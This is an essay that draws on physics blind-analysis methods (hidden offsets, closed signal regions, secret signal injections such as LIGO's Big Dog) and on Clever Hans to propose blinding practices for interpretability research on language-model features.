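# Blind analysis in physics and blinded trials in medicine as templates for interpretability research

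## Why does it matter whether a researcher knows the hoped-for answer?

In blind analysis, which is common in nuclear and particle physics, scientists hide part of their data or results from themselves until they have decided how to analyse them. In a blinded medical trial, patients, doctors or assessors do not know who received the treatment under test. Both forms of blinding keep information from people whose choices or judgements it could influence. Interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings, has no established practice of blinding, although the same researcher often proposes the hypothesis, writes the test data and judges the result.

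### The horse that seemed to add

In 1904 a Berlin horse named Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched him that September and found no trick. Hans could answer strangers correctly even when his owner, Mr. von Osten, was away. Over the following weeks, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that settled the matter, and he reports the figures in *Clever Hans* (1911).

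Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, so that the horse's tiredness or mood could not explain the difference. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated each sum knowing the total. With numbers printed on cards, he scored 8% when the questioner didn't know the number and 98% when the questioner did. Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans needed to see the questioner, and Pfungst eventually spotted why. People unknowingly bent their heads slightly after asking, then jerked them up a tiny amount when the taps reached the number they were waiting for.

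Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out, but his keeper was standing by and knew those four answers. Keeping the questioner ignorant was therefore not enough. Von Osten, who was honest, believed that the horse heard his inner speech, and he ran tests to prove it. The results were almost exactly what he expected. Hans never failed in the 28 trials where the theory predicted success, and he failed in 95% of the 20 where it predicted failure. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave correct answers even in conditions where he supposedly could not hear.

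### How expectation gets into a result

In physics, a researcher's expectations can affect the analysis rather than the thing being measured. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this experimenter's bias, a usually unintended distortion of the result by the researcher's expectations or hopes. They quote Frank Dunnington's warning, attached to his 1932 measurement of the electron, that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value". Researchers can't estimate the size of this bias and add it to the error bars, as they can with a badly calibrated instrument, so they can only prevent it.

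Klein and Roodman describe three routes. The first is choosing analysis settings by their effect on the result. Physicists isolate the events they care about with a series of selection rules, or cuts, and there is often a wide range of values for a cut that are equally defensible. Suppose 2,500 events pass through ten cuts, each of which truly keeps 90%. About 870 should survive, give or take 30. If the analyst has nudged each cut so that it keeps just 1% more events than it should in the region of interest, the surplus compounds to about 90 events:

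(1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.1

That is an apparent signal of three standard deviations with no real effect behind it. Klein and Roodman add that tuning alone does not easily produce a bias of 1% per cut, which takes hard work, a lucky fluctuation at the start, or a sensitive spot in the analysis.

The second route, keeping or rejecting individual cases, is cruder. In a search for something rare, a single event may decide the result, and almost any event looks odd in some way on close inspection. Researchers find reasons to keep or reject the event depending on whether they hope for a discovery or expect nothing.

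Researchers who know the hoped-for answer may also stop looking for mistakes once they get it. Every analysis contains errors, and people look hardest for them when the answer seems wrong. Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s clustered about 17 km/s from the later value. One post-mortem suggested that investigators had kept making corrections until they neared the accepted figure, then stopped. Klein and Roodman think stopping early in this way is probably the most common form of the bias in their field.

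The evidence that any of this happened is suggestive. Klein and Roodman took the published histories of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, and found that new measurements agreed better with the average at the time (a misfit score of 131) than with the modern value (250), where about 83 would be normal. But they chose the four quantities themselves, and laboratories that share a technique also share its undiscovered faults, which would produce the same pattern. The case for blinding in physics is that it takes relatively little effort and removes a doubt that nobody can remove otherwise.

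Researchers don't need to be blinded all the time. While exploring, they are looking for a hypothesis and may examine anything and change course at will. Confirmation means testing a hypothesis already stated, on evidence that did not suggest it. Problems arise when exploration is mistaken for confirmation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen versions of a prompt, the text given to a model, before settling on one. This is ordinary development work, not misconduct, but the researcher may have chosen that version because it produced the expected pattern, and a reader who sees only that version cannot tell.

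### What interpretability researchers claim

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers work with these activations, which are hard to read directly because a single unit, or neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

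Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations that is said to represent one concept. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the original activations closely while using only a few of its many features at a time. The researchers used it to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, the company's summary of the work, lists legal language among the things these features represent, and the legal language feature will serve as the example from here on. The autoencoder supplies the feature's direction and its strength on each token, but a person concluded that it represents legal language after looking at where it was active.

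Such a name can stand for several different claims. The weakest is that one can tell from the activations as a whole whether a passage is legal text. A researcher shows this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The probe establishes that the information is present, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model does not necessarily use it.

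A more informative claim about the feature itself is that it is active mostly on legal text (specificity) and on most legal text (sensitivity). Bricken and colleagues checked both properties for a feature they named Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Sensitivity was weaker, since the feature missed some common Arabic prefixes that a neighbouring feature was active on.

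To test whether the model depends on the feature, the researcher can use ablation, which means switching a component off or replacing it and seeing how the output changes. Here the researcher sets the legal feature to zero while the model reads a contract. If the model becomes worse at predicting the next legal term, the feature mattered. But as Hu and colleagues point out, the effect does not show what the feature was doing, and a missing effect may only mean that other components compensated.

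The most ambitious claim is about a circuit, a set of connected components said to carry out one task together. In the legal example, the claim might be that certain components detect the phrasing of a contract and activate the feature, which then makes later components favour words like "hereinafter". To support this claim, a researcher has to intervene on the connections as well as the components.

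### Where the researcher chooses

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a feature responds to legal language. She first has to choose which feature to study. Several may be active on contracts, and she will naturally take the cleanest. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the features they examined in detail were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". That selection is reasonable for proving that clean features exist, but it would be a poor guide to how clean the typical feature is, which they studied separately.

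Zhang and Ashley (2026) made such a choice in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, a study close to the example. They looked inside three open models for 26 "factors", stock fact patterns from trade-secret disputes such as a company's failure to take security measures. They ranked features by how well each separated passages with the factor from passages without it, then tested the top-ranked features on new passages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best single feature averaged about 0.95, against 0.53 to 0.58 for five features drawn at random. But to catalogue where each factor is located, they also chose the best of three layers by its score on those same test passages. This is the first of Klein and Roodman's routes. They took it openly, and it made little difference here, since the chosen layer typically beat the next best by 0.011.

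The choice of prompts can also mislead our researcher. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT whose most activating sentences, in one collection of text, all pointed to song titles. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top examples had nothing to do with songs. Likewise, if contracts are the only formal prose in our researcher's collection, a feature for formal prose would look like a feature for law.

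The metric can also make a feature look better than it is. Only 25% of tokens were Arabic when the Arabic feature was barely active, compared with 98% when it was highly active. The assessment of the feature therefore depends on the researcher's judgement about how much activity counts as "on". Ablation results likewise depend on what replaces the removed component and how the researcher measures the damage, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that findings about circuits change under equally defensible analysis choices.

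The choice of comparison matters even more. Legal passages are easier to distinguish from recipes than from insurance brochures. Zhang and Ashley ran a useful check with a classifier that used only words and word pairs, with no access to the model's internals, and it too separated the passages almost perfectly. As they acknowledge, their scores therefore cannot show whether a model represents a legal situation or only registers the usual wording. They also did no ablation, which might have shown whether the models use the information. Another possible comparison is with a network that has random weights and so has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, collects cases where probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of such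 networks.

The last step is choosing examples for the paper. Researchers usually print the passages on which the feature was most active. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people reading such lists project their own concepts onto models that may be using unfamiliar ones. If one passage in the list is a sermon, the researcher can drop it as noise or consider whether the feature is about solemn commands. Her hopes will influence that decision, which is the second route again. The third route appears when an ablation has no effect. She suspects a bug in her code, searches for one, and quite possibly finds it. She might not have searched if the ablation had worked the first time.

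Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists cherry-picking and confirmation bias among the reasons for an overly optimistic picture. Both are informed judgements rather than measurements. The failures above show that researchers have a great deal of freedom and that convincing explanations can be wrong. Nobody knows how often researchers' hopes influence the way they use that freedom, and much the same was true in physics.

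### When the researcher writes the data

Dunnington wrote that "One cannot, of course, alter or change natural phenomena", so he saw a danger only in the corrections. A physicist's collisions come from nature and a medical researcher's outcomes come from patients, but an interpretability researcher often writes the test cases herself. If she believes that the feature responds to legal language, she will write passages that sound legal to her, full of "whereas" and "the aforementioned party", and her non-legal passages will be chatty. The feature will then separate the two sets whether it tracks law, formality or a few old-fashioned words. Hiding the scores from her afterwards would not help, because her expectation has already shaped the data. Her position is closer to that of Hans's questioner than to Dunnington's, because she knows the answer and also supplies the input to what she is studying.

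Some researchers don't write their own test passages. Bricken and colleagues measured their features on a large body of existing text, so nobody had written the Arabic in it to suit the hypothesis. Zhang and Ashley had one language model generate their passages, a second label them and a third settle disagreements. But their training and test passages came from the same procedure, so any habit of phrasing in the training set would recur in the test set and be mistaken for confirmation.

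### What a researcher can be blind to

Blinding to the result is the form of blinding closest to that used in physics. Christensen, a social scientist, relays a definition from Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, in which researchers complete every analytical decision and debug every program before they see the relevant results. A custodian, which can be a person or a program, holds the results until then and takes no part in the analysis. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, written for psychologists, gives this role to a data manager and has a separate analyst plan the tests. In the legal study, a custodian would run the ablation and withhold the numbers until the researcher had fixed her metric, her comparison and her rule for discarding odd passages.

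Blinding to the assignment hides which condition a case belongs to, as when a doctor does not know which patients got the drug. Here a rater would score how legal each sample of the model's text sounded without knowing whether the legal feature or an unrelated feature had been switched off. This protects the scoring from the rater's expectations but does not correct for slanted prompts.

A researcher can also be blind to whether there is any effect to find. She might receive ten features to explain, including some from a network with random weights, and be free to answer that a feature means nothing. The features from the random network are called blanks. Without them, it is hard to distinguish a researcher who finds real meanings from one who sees meaning in every feature.

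Zhang and Ashley combined the last two forms in a check on their passages. A human audit compared 220 passages with the factor definitions, with the models' labels hidden. Twelve of the passages were blanks, which contained no factor. The audit agreed with the labels on 217 passages, including all twelve blanks. With so few blanks, an auditor who wrongly saw a factor in one blank out of twenty would still judge all of them correctly about 54% of the time. The audit covered only the passage labels, and nobody judged the features blind.

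## How do physicists hide a result while they are still analysing it?

Frank Dunnington, who warned from experience against working toward a certain value, hid the result from himself in his 1932 measurement of the ratio between the electron's charge and its mass. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle near 340 degrees, but not exactly 340. Without knowing the exact angle, he could take data, work out corrections and look for faults, but he could not calculate the final number. According to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003), he measured the angle accurately only when he was ready to publish.

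A group at the University of California, Irvine, did something similar in the 1980s, when they tested Newton's law of gravity by measuring how strongly nearby weights twisted a suspended balance. The answer depended on the mass of a 43-gram weight. The group knew this mass only to within 1%, but they were looking for departures from Newton's law as small as one part in 10,000. Someone outside the group kept the exact mass from them until the analysis was complete. Klein and Roodman, who describe the experiment, think few modern experiments can copy it. In a complex detector, withholding the measurements of one part rarely hides the answer, and physicists often need precise measurements of the parts for calibration long before the analysis ends. Most teams now hide something in the data or the software instead.

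### How strong is the evidence of bias?

The historical evidence for experimenter's bias in physics is weaker than the popularity of blinding suggests. Klein and Roodman rely mainly on the four histories described earlier. They measure disagreement with chi-squared, which divides each measurement's distance from a reference value by that measurement's error bar, then squares the results and adds them up. New measurements were closer to the averages of the time than to the modern values. But their chi-squared against the averages of the time was 131, well above the 83 that chance alone would typically give, so they did not agree with earlier results suspiciously well.

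Roodman gives an example of measurements whose agreement looks too good. Fourteen measurements of the ratio between two particle lifetimes gave a chi-squared of 4.5, where 13 would be typical. Chance produces a value that low only 1.5% of the time, but particle physicists publish many averages, and a few will agree this closely by luck.

Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, uses Klein and Roodman's review to reach the opposite conclusion to theirs. He points out that the large jumps in their four histories coincide with large gains in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had switched to a new technique, not changed which result they hoped for. A new technique could explain the jumps, but it does not rule out bias. Earlier measurements could have clustered because laboratories shared a fault or because they stopped looking for faults once they agreed, and a better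 instrument would expose either mistake. The historical record cannot settle whether bias played a part, so the choice to blind an analysis depends largely on the drawbacks of each method.

### Closing off part of the data

The simplest method is to hide the signal region, the part of the data where the effect would appear. Physicists usually trace its modern use to E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory around 1990. The team was looking for a neutral kaon, a short-lived particle, decaying into a muon and an electron. Standard theory did not predict this decay, and the experiment could have detected it if it happened once in 10¹¹ decays. At that sensitivity, a single event could determine whether the team claimed a discovery.

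The team described each candidate event by two numbers: the combined mass of the muon and electron, and their combined momentum sideways to the beam. They worked out that real events would fall in a small rectangle on a plot of these numbers, and they hid the events inside it while they studied those around it. Most of the background came from an ordinary decay in which a pion turned into a muon on its way through the detector, and these events had a lower combined mass. The team tuned their cuts using events with too much sideways momentum to be real. When the cuts were final, they looked inside the rectangle, found no events, and published an upper limit on how often the decay they were searching for can happen.

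This method works only if physicists know in advance where the signal would be and can estimate the background there without looking. They usually estimate the background by extrapolating from neighbouring data. Klein and Roodman advise hiding a somewhat larger region than the final one, because a team can shrink the region while still blind but cannot enlarge it.

Physicists still use this method. *Search for a Heavy-philic W' Boson using Proton-Proton Collisions* (2025) describes a search for a hypothetical particle with ATLAS, a detector at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. A neural network scored each collision, and the analysts did not look at its scores for real data in the two regions where the particle might appear. They chose the network's design and all the cuts using simulated collisions. They kept open a third region throughout, which would contain almost none of the new particles,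 to check that they understood the main background.

The serious objection to closing off data is that analysts may miss something large and unexpected. Klein and Roodman relay a story from the physicist Burton Richter, whose team was looking for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had found that it happened less than about once in a million decays, so the team concentrated on reducing background. Then they heard that physicists at CERN had seen it about once in 10,000 decays. Richter changed one setting and found the signal, which "could have been seen on the first day". Klein and Roodman mention no deliberate blinding, although Golub cites the story as a case where blinding obstructed an experiment. Richter's team had not looked because they trusted an earlier result, which is itself a way for expectation to distort research. The story still shows that a team can miss a large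 signal in a region it doesn't examine.

Searches for dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe, offer clearer examples. Loer (2019), in *Blinding Strategies for Dark Matter Searches*, describes a run of the CDMSlite detector in which a source of clustered events suddenly appeared in the signal region. A team with that region closed would not have seen it. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* reports that physicists on the LUX detector rejected a closed region because they needed to examine all their data to identify the few stray particles that got through the shielding. False discoveries have been common in open-ended searches for new particles, but in those searches nobody knows which region to close.

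### Adding a secret number to the answer

In a precision measurement, all the data contribute to the answer, so physicists have no signal region to close. Instead, they can add a hidden offset to the answer. The KTeV team at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, introduced this method in the 1990s while measuring a slight difference between matter and antimatter in how kaons decay. Two earlier experiments had obtained 7.4 and 23, in units of 10⁻⁴, with error bars of about 6 each. Most recent theoretical estimates were near or below 10. Anyone on the team might reasonably have hoped for one of these numbers.

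KTeV's fitting program therefore displayed a disguised value:

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

A random number generator chose both the sign and the constant C, and nobody on the team knew either. It drew C from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60, while the team was aiming for a precision of 1 to 2. Suppose the hidden result is 20, the sign is negative and C is −35. The program shows −55. If a better calibration raises the hidden result to 23, the program shows −58. The analysts can see that the calibration moved the result by 3, which they need to know to estimate their errors, but not whether it moved the result up or down.

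The team found the hidden sign too restrictive and removed it early so that they could evaluate their systematic errors, which come from the apparatus and method instead of from chance. Golub takes this as evidence that excessive blinding interferes with the search for errors. That holds for the sign, but the team kept the offset in place until a week before they announced the result, and Klein and Roodman report that the offset did not impede selecting events, making corrections or subtracting background.

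*Observation of Direct CP Violation in K_S,L to ππ Decays* (Alavi-Harati, Albuquerque and colleagues) reported a value of 28.0, with an uncertainty of 3.0 from chance and 2.8 from systematic errors. This was higher than either earlier measurement and almost three times what most theorists expected. If the team had seen it halfway through the analysis, they would have had an obvious reason to look for mistakes that had made it too high. Blinding protects a measurement from the analysts' hopes but not from other sources of error, and the value later changed. *The Final Measurement of Epsilon'/Epsilon from KTeV* (2009), based on the full data, gives 19.2 with an uncertainty of 2.1. The difference between matter and antimatter remained well established, but its measured size fell by about twice the first paper's combined uncertainty.

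A hidden offset works for a single number that analysts can separate from the rest of their work, but not if they can read the answer off a graph. Physicists on BABAR, an experiment in California, had this problem when they compared the decay times of particles called B mesons with those of their antimatter counterparts, because the difference they were measuring was visible as a gap between two curves. They therefore mirrored one of the curves and shifted the zero of the time axis by a secret amount. They also stopped drawing the fitted curve over the data, because its smooth shape would have revealed the answer, and judged the fit from the differences between the data and the curve. They later found that plotting both kinds of particle together hid the difference well enough.

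The size of the offset also matters. In *DESI DR1 Lyα forest* (2025), which uses light from distant objects to measure how the universe expands, the team added random offsets to two of their results. For the growth rate of cosmic structure, they drew the offset from a bell curve whose width, 0.14, equalled the uncertainty they expected. The offset turned out to be only 0.02, so the displayed value was almost correct, but the team could not have known that and were still blind to the exact value. However, if the displayed value had been five or six error bars from the expected one, the team could have inferred that the true value was probably surprising too, because an offset drawn from that curve would rarely be so large. KTeV's offset was typically 30 to 60 times the precision its team wanted, so the displayed value revealed far less about the true one.

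Cosmologists also disagree about where in the chain of calculations to hide the answer. The DESI team disguised it at the last step because they were reusing already unblinded measurements from an earlier DESI analysis. *Alcock-Paczynski Blinding Scheme for the Ly-α Forest Analysis* (2026) argues that late blinding gives weaker protection while researchers are still developing their software, and that someone can bypass it by running a different program on the same data. Its scheme alters the data soon after the first processing step, so that every later program works on disguised input. *Smokescreen* (2026), a software package for the same field, shifts the measured data to imitate a different universe and encrypts the original file to prevent accidental unblinding. According to its description, any such disguise must give a physically reasonable false result, allow the usual checks for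 errors to work, and be easy to apply and remove but hard to remove by mistake.

### Spoiling the count

Some experiments get their answer by counting events. An analyst can always count the events in a file, so an offset in the fitting program hides little. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO), a tank of heavy water in a Canadian mine, had this problem. Neutrinos from the sun occasionally knocked neutrons loose in the water, and the team used the number of neutrons to work out the number of neutrinos. SNO had already published one measurement. For the next, the team dissolved two tonnes of salt in the water to catch more neutrons, and they did not want the first answer to influence the second.

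The team first added neutrons from another source. Muons from cosmic rays also release neutrons in the tank, and these look almost identical to those released by neutrinos. The team normally discarded everything recorded in the 20 seconds after a muon. For the blind analysis, they left a small gap in this rule, close to the 5 milliseconds that a loose neutron typically lasts before an atom captures it. The analysts did not know when the gap began or how wide it was. It let in roughly as many neutrons from muons as they expected from neutrinos, and they could remove all the added neutrons at the end by closing the gap.

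Adding events still leaves a clue, because the real number cannot be larger than the number in the file. If the file seems to contain too few events, analysts may search harder for neutrons they have missed than for background they have left in. To prevent this, SNO also withheld an unknown fraction of the data. Ahmed, Anthony and colleagues report in *Measurement of the Total Active 8B Solar Neutrino Flux* that the fraction was less than 30%, and that the formula for converting neutrons to neutrinos also included an unknown factor. With all three measures in place, analysts could not tell from the count whether the answer was high or low.

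The first measurement had given 5.09 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second. The blind measurement gave 4.90 million under the same assumption about the neutrinos' energies, and the difference is well within the uncertainties. This agreement is stronger evidence than it would be in an open analysis, because nobody could have steered the second result toward the first.

This method requires false events that the analysts cannot tell from real ones and a reliable way to remove them later. Simulated events work only if the simulation reproduces the detector's noise and quirks. When events come in related groups, a team has to remove whole blocks of time rather than single events. SNO added false neutrons only to hide the true count, not to test whether the analysts could spot them.

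### Practising on a small part of the data

A team can also develop its whole analysis on a small open sample, then apply it unchanged to the rest. Physicists call this data prescaling. The neutrino experiment MiniBooNE opened 0.5% of its data and also used a hidden signal region. The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO tuned one search on 10% of the data, then discarded that 10%.

Prescaling addresses biased cuts like those in Klein and Roodman's example, where ten cuts are applied to 2,500 events and a 1% bias in each creates a false signal of 3.1 standard deviations. The false signal appears because the analyst tuned the cuts to chance fluctuations in one set of data. The first cut, for example, keeps 2,250 events, give or take 15, so chance alone shifts the fraction it keeps by about 0.7%. An analyst who picks whichever setting benefits from these fluctuations can therefore get most of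 the 1% bias from chance. Fresh data have different fluctuations, so the same cuts produce no surplus on average.

The open sample must therefore be small or stay out of the final result. If an analyst creates a false signal of 3.1 standard deviations in 10% of the data and adds in the other 90%, the signal falls to about 1.0 standard deviation, because its significance scales with the square root of the open fraction. With a 30% open sample, it falls only to 1.7. Klein and Roodman advise discarding the open sample once it exceeds about 30%.

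A small sample gives little information about rare background events. If a team opens 10% of the data and sees none, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average of more than three in a sample that size. The remaining 90% could still contain an average of up to 27. Loer found no good rule for choosing the fraction to open. The sample also has to represent the rest of the data, so a team should select it at random, and often enough to cover changes in the detector or the beam.

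Prescaling does not protect against choices that would bias the analysis of any amount of data. Loer gives the example of a background that two formulas describe equally well. If the analyst picks the one that leaves the expected signal, the same formula will leave the same false signal in the other 90% of the data. A hidden offset would protect better here, because the analyst could not see which formula gave the expected answer.

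### Muon g-2, a modern case

The most elaborate recent example is Muon g-2, an experiment at Fermilab that took data from 2018 to 2023. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and both act as small magnets. The strength of the muon's magnet differs slightly from the value in the simplest theory, and physicists call the difference the anomaly. They can calculate it very precisely, so a disagreement between calculation and measurement could reveal unknown particles. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a disagreement of more than 3.5 standard deviations, which amounted to only about 2.4 parts per million of the anomaly. Many people hoped the Fermilab experiment would confirm it.

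In the experiment, muons circle a ring inside a magnetic field while their spin slowly rotates relative to their direction of travel. When they decay they release positrons, and the number of energetic positrons reaching the detectors rises and falls as the spin turns. The team divides the frequency of this rise and fall by a measure of the magnetic field to get the anomaly, so the result depends on timing.

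The first layer of blinding in Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment was in the clock. Two Fermilab staff from outside the collaboration shifted the master clock from its nominal 40 megahertz to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz (Albahri, Anastasi and colleagues, 2021, *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon*). Only these two knew the setting, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* The shift distorted every recorded time by the same unknown proportion. The possible settings covered a range of 50 parts per million, which was about 20 times the disagreement between theory and experiment and about 390 times the final precision of 127 parts per billion. The team checked that the clock was steady by mixing its signal with that of a second clock, whose frequency was also secret.

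The second layer was in the software. Each analysis group chose a phrase, which a standard program turned into an offset of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction. The same phrase always gave the same offset, so a group could compare its own results from one day to the next without seeing the offset. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes five teams working this way on the last and largest part of the data, using four methods of reconstructing the positrons.

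The clock alone would not have been enough, because all five teams used the same one and could have compared their answers early, then unintentionally adjusted their work until they agreed. Giving each team a separate software offset made such comparisons meaningless. Klein and Roodman argue that independent analyses are generally good at catching errors but are a weaker defence against bias, and Loer adds that several groups who expect the same answer can each drift toward it.

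Unblinding took place in two stages. After each group had finished its analysis, estimated its errors and had its work reviewed by others, all the groups switched to a common offset that none of them knew. They could then compare results and track down disagreements without learning the answer. For the first result, in 2021, the collaboration removed the common offset and corrected the clock only after deciding to publish. *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2* says this decision had to be unanimous. Gizmodo reported that 170 scientists watched on a video call as someone opened the envelope containing the clock setting.

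Even so, the published results contained an error. Each positron that struck a detector briefly drained its power supply, making the detector slightly less sensitive to the next positron. The analysts had noticed a small unexplained drift in the earlier data. The possible causes they considered would have shifted the answer in opposite directions, so not all of them corrected for the drift, and they allowed for it in the uncertainty. While working on the final data, they traced the cause and confirmed it with laser tests on one detector station. Aguillard and colleagues now correct the earlier results by 40 to 60 parts per billion. That is small compared with the first result's uncertainty of 460 parts per billion, but it would have mattered for the final result, whose uncertainty is 127. Blinding could not have prevented this error, because it did not arise from anyone wanting a particular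 result.

### What a team may change after looking

Physicists may still change an analysis after unblinding it. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result that the team knows is wrong merely because the analysis was blind. They ask that the paper state which steps came after unblinding, and that the team decide beforehand how to handle foreseeable problems. If a hidden region turns out to contain obvious background because someone forgot a cut, the team may count those events as background and accept a weaker result, or apply the missing cut and work out how the late change affects the statistics. They may not adjust cuts to keep or remove particular events.

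SNO's third measurement is a good example of disclosing changes made after unblinding. The team unblinded its data on 2 May 2008 and found that three separate analyses did not quite match. *Measurement of the Solar Neutrino Flux with an Array of Neutron Detectors* (2008) lists two repairs. The team corrected mistakes in the inputs to the final fits, which brought the reported uncertainties into line and left the central values unchanged. It also replaced a faulty method for locating the peak of one distribution. According to *Independent Measurement of the Total Active 8B Solar Neutrino Flux* (2008), the affected number then agreed with the other two analyses. The old measurements of the speed of light suggest that agreement is a risky reason to stop looking for errors, but readers can judge the repairs for themselves because they know what changed and when.

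The Irvine gravity group was stricter. They improved their analysis after learning the exact mass, but still published the earlier result and reported the improvements later. Golub says that they published an analysis known to be wrong just because it was blind. Klein and Roodman mention improvements but no known error, so their account does not support that claim. Publishing both versions also shows readers how much the result changed after unblinding.

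### Whether it is worth the trouble

Blind analysis takes longer to design and carry out, and Symmetry reports that some scientists resent spending time on fake data. Klein and Roodman reply that in their examples it slowed the work only because people checked more carefully before unblinding. BABAR used the delay to have colleagues review the method of each analysis while the result was still hidden. Neither side offers measurements of the time lost or the errors avoided.

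Golub concludes that blinding has little place in physics and that physicists should rely on character instead. His objection is strong against closed regions, which can conceal a fault in the detector or an unexpected discovery. It is much weaker against a hidden offset, which leaves all the data open to inspection and takes only a few lines of code. Relying on character also doesn't address the kind of bias at issue, which can affect even honest and careful physicists such as Dunnington, who did not trust himself to know the angle.

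Klein and Roodman say that none of their techniques, and perhaps no blind technique, works when people identify signals or reject background by inspecting events one at a time. A physicist can fix a numerical cut before seeing its effect on the answer, but someone who decides whether a single event counts by looking at it sees the effect of that choice while making it. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they name a feature by reading the passages on which it was active.

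## What does a secretly planted signal test that hidden data cannot?

Hiding the data gives little protection against bias when people judge events one at a time, but physicists can still test those judgements through secret signal injection. A few people add a false signal to real data without telling the analysts, who inspect it, debate it and reach a verdict in their usual way. The injectors then compare the verdict with what they planted.

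Hiding the signal region or adding a hidden offset guards against analysts' hopes influencing the result, but it does not test whether they would find a real effect. A search with a faulty cut that discards every real signal will find nothing, whether or not the analysts were blind.

Hiding data also does not show what else the procedure might accept as a discovery. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, describes a strictly blind search from 2003 for short bursts of gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. The team set its threshold in advance so that noise had a 5% chance of passing, and one event passed, which turned out to be the sound of a propeller plane. A lost pilot had flown over the site in Washington state, where private planes are not allowed, and the noise had got into two detectors just as a third recorded a small upward fluctuation. The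 team's hopes had not produced the event, but blinding had not revealed that the procedure could accept a plane's noise as a gravitational wave. The team then argued bitterly over whether they could remove the event after seeing the data.

LIGO's physicists also add many simulated signals openly, to train and test their search programs. These open tests can measure how often a program picks up a signal of a given strength. They can't show how people would respond to a signal they thought might be real, including whether they would write a discovery paper, because everyone knows the signal is simulated.

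### The Big Dog

By 2010 astronomers had convincing indirect evidence for gravitational waves, but nobody had detected one directly. LIGO was searching with detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, alongside the Virgo detector in Italy. Each detector monitored the distance between hanging masses, which a passing wave would change very slightly.

The two collaborations let a small team plant signals during the observing run from July 2009 to October 2010. Under the rules described in *LIGO-Virgo "firedrills"* (Katsavounidis, 2021), the team could plant a few signals or none, and it recorded what it had done in a sealed "envelope". Each injection also left a trace in the recorded data, and everyone else promised under an honour code not to look at the channels that held it. The analysts had to write up any discovery as a finished paper, which they would submit unchanged if the envelope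 turned out to be empty.

Because the rules allowed for no injections, the analysts had to treat the first strong candidate as possibly real. If they had known that the data contained a false signal, they could have dismissed that candidate as the planted one.

On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a strong signal that rose in pitch as physicists expect when two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. Jonah Kanner, then a graduate student, was on call that night. He and Alan Weinstein recall in Nautilus that nine people in the United States and Italy discussed the signal by phone for about half an hour, then had robotic telescopes look for a flash of light. The telescopes found nothing convincing. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists named it the Big Dog.

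They spent the next six months trying to explain it away. The signal was strong in both LIGO detectors and weaker in Virgo. They initially estimated that noise had much less than a 1% chance of producing it, and after careful analysis they estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. To estimate rates like this, LIGO's physicists shift one detector's record in time relative to the other's. A real wave reaches both detectors within about a hundredth of a second, so any match between the shifted records should be accidental.

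Weinstein discusses a weakness of this method. A very loud event stays in each detector's record after the shift, where it can pair with ordinary noise and inflate the estimate. Physicists call these pairs "little dogs". Analysts can recognise and remove them, but by then they know which choice makes the discovery look stronger. Weinstein knows of no right answer and suggests calculating the rate with and without them. Hiding the event can't prevent such choices, because analysts have to study it closely to decide whether it is real.

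Hundreds of people commented on the paper, and they struggled to agree on whether to call the signal a detection, a discovery or only evidence. They settled on the title "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black ...". A separate committee checked the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, about 300 people gathered in a hotel conference room in California, and another 100 joined by video. LIGO's director, Jay Marx, opened the envelope and revealed that the Big Dog was an injection.

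The contents of the envelope did not quite match the paper. The injectors had simulated a neutron star merging with a black hole, but the analysts had found two black holes, and the planted source was nowhere near Canis Major. According to LIGO, it emerged within hours that the injection team had used old software with two errors. An outdated model of the wave made the neutron star look like a second black hole, and a wrong sign in the signal sent to one detector shifted the source's apparent position in the sky. When the analysts allowed for both errors, they recovered the correct description.

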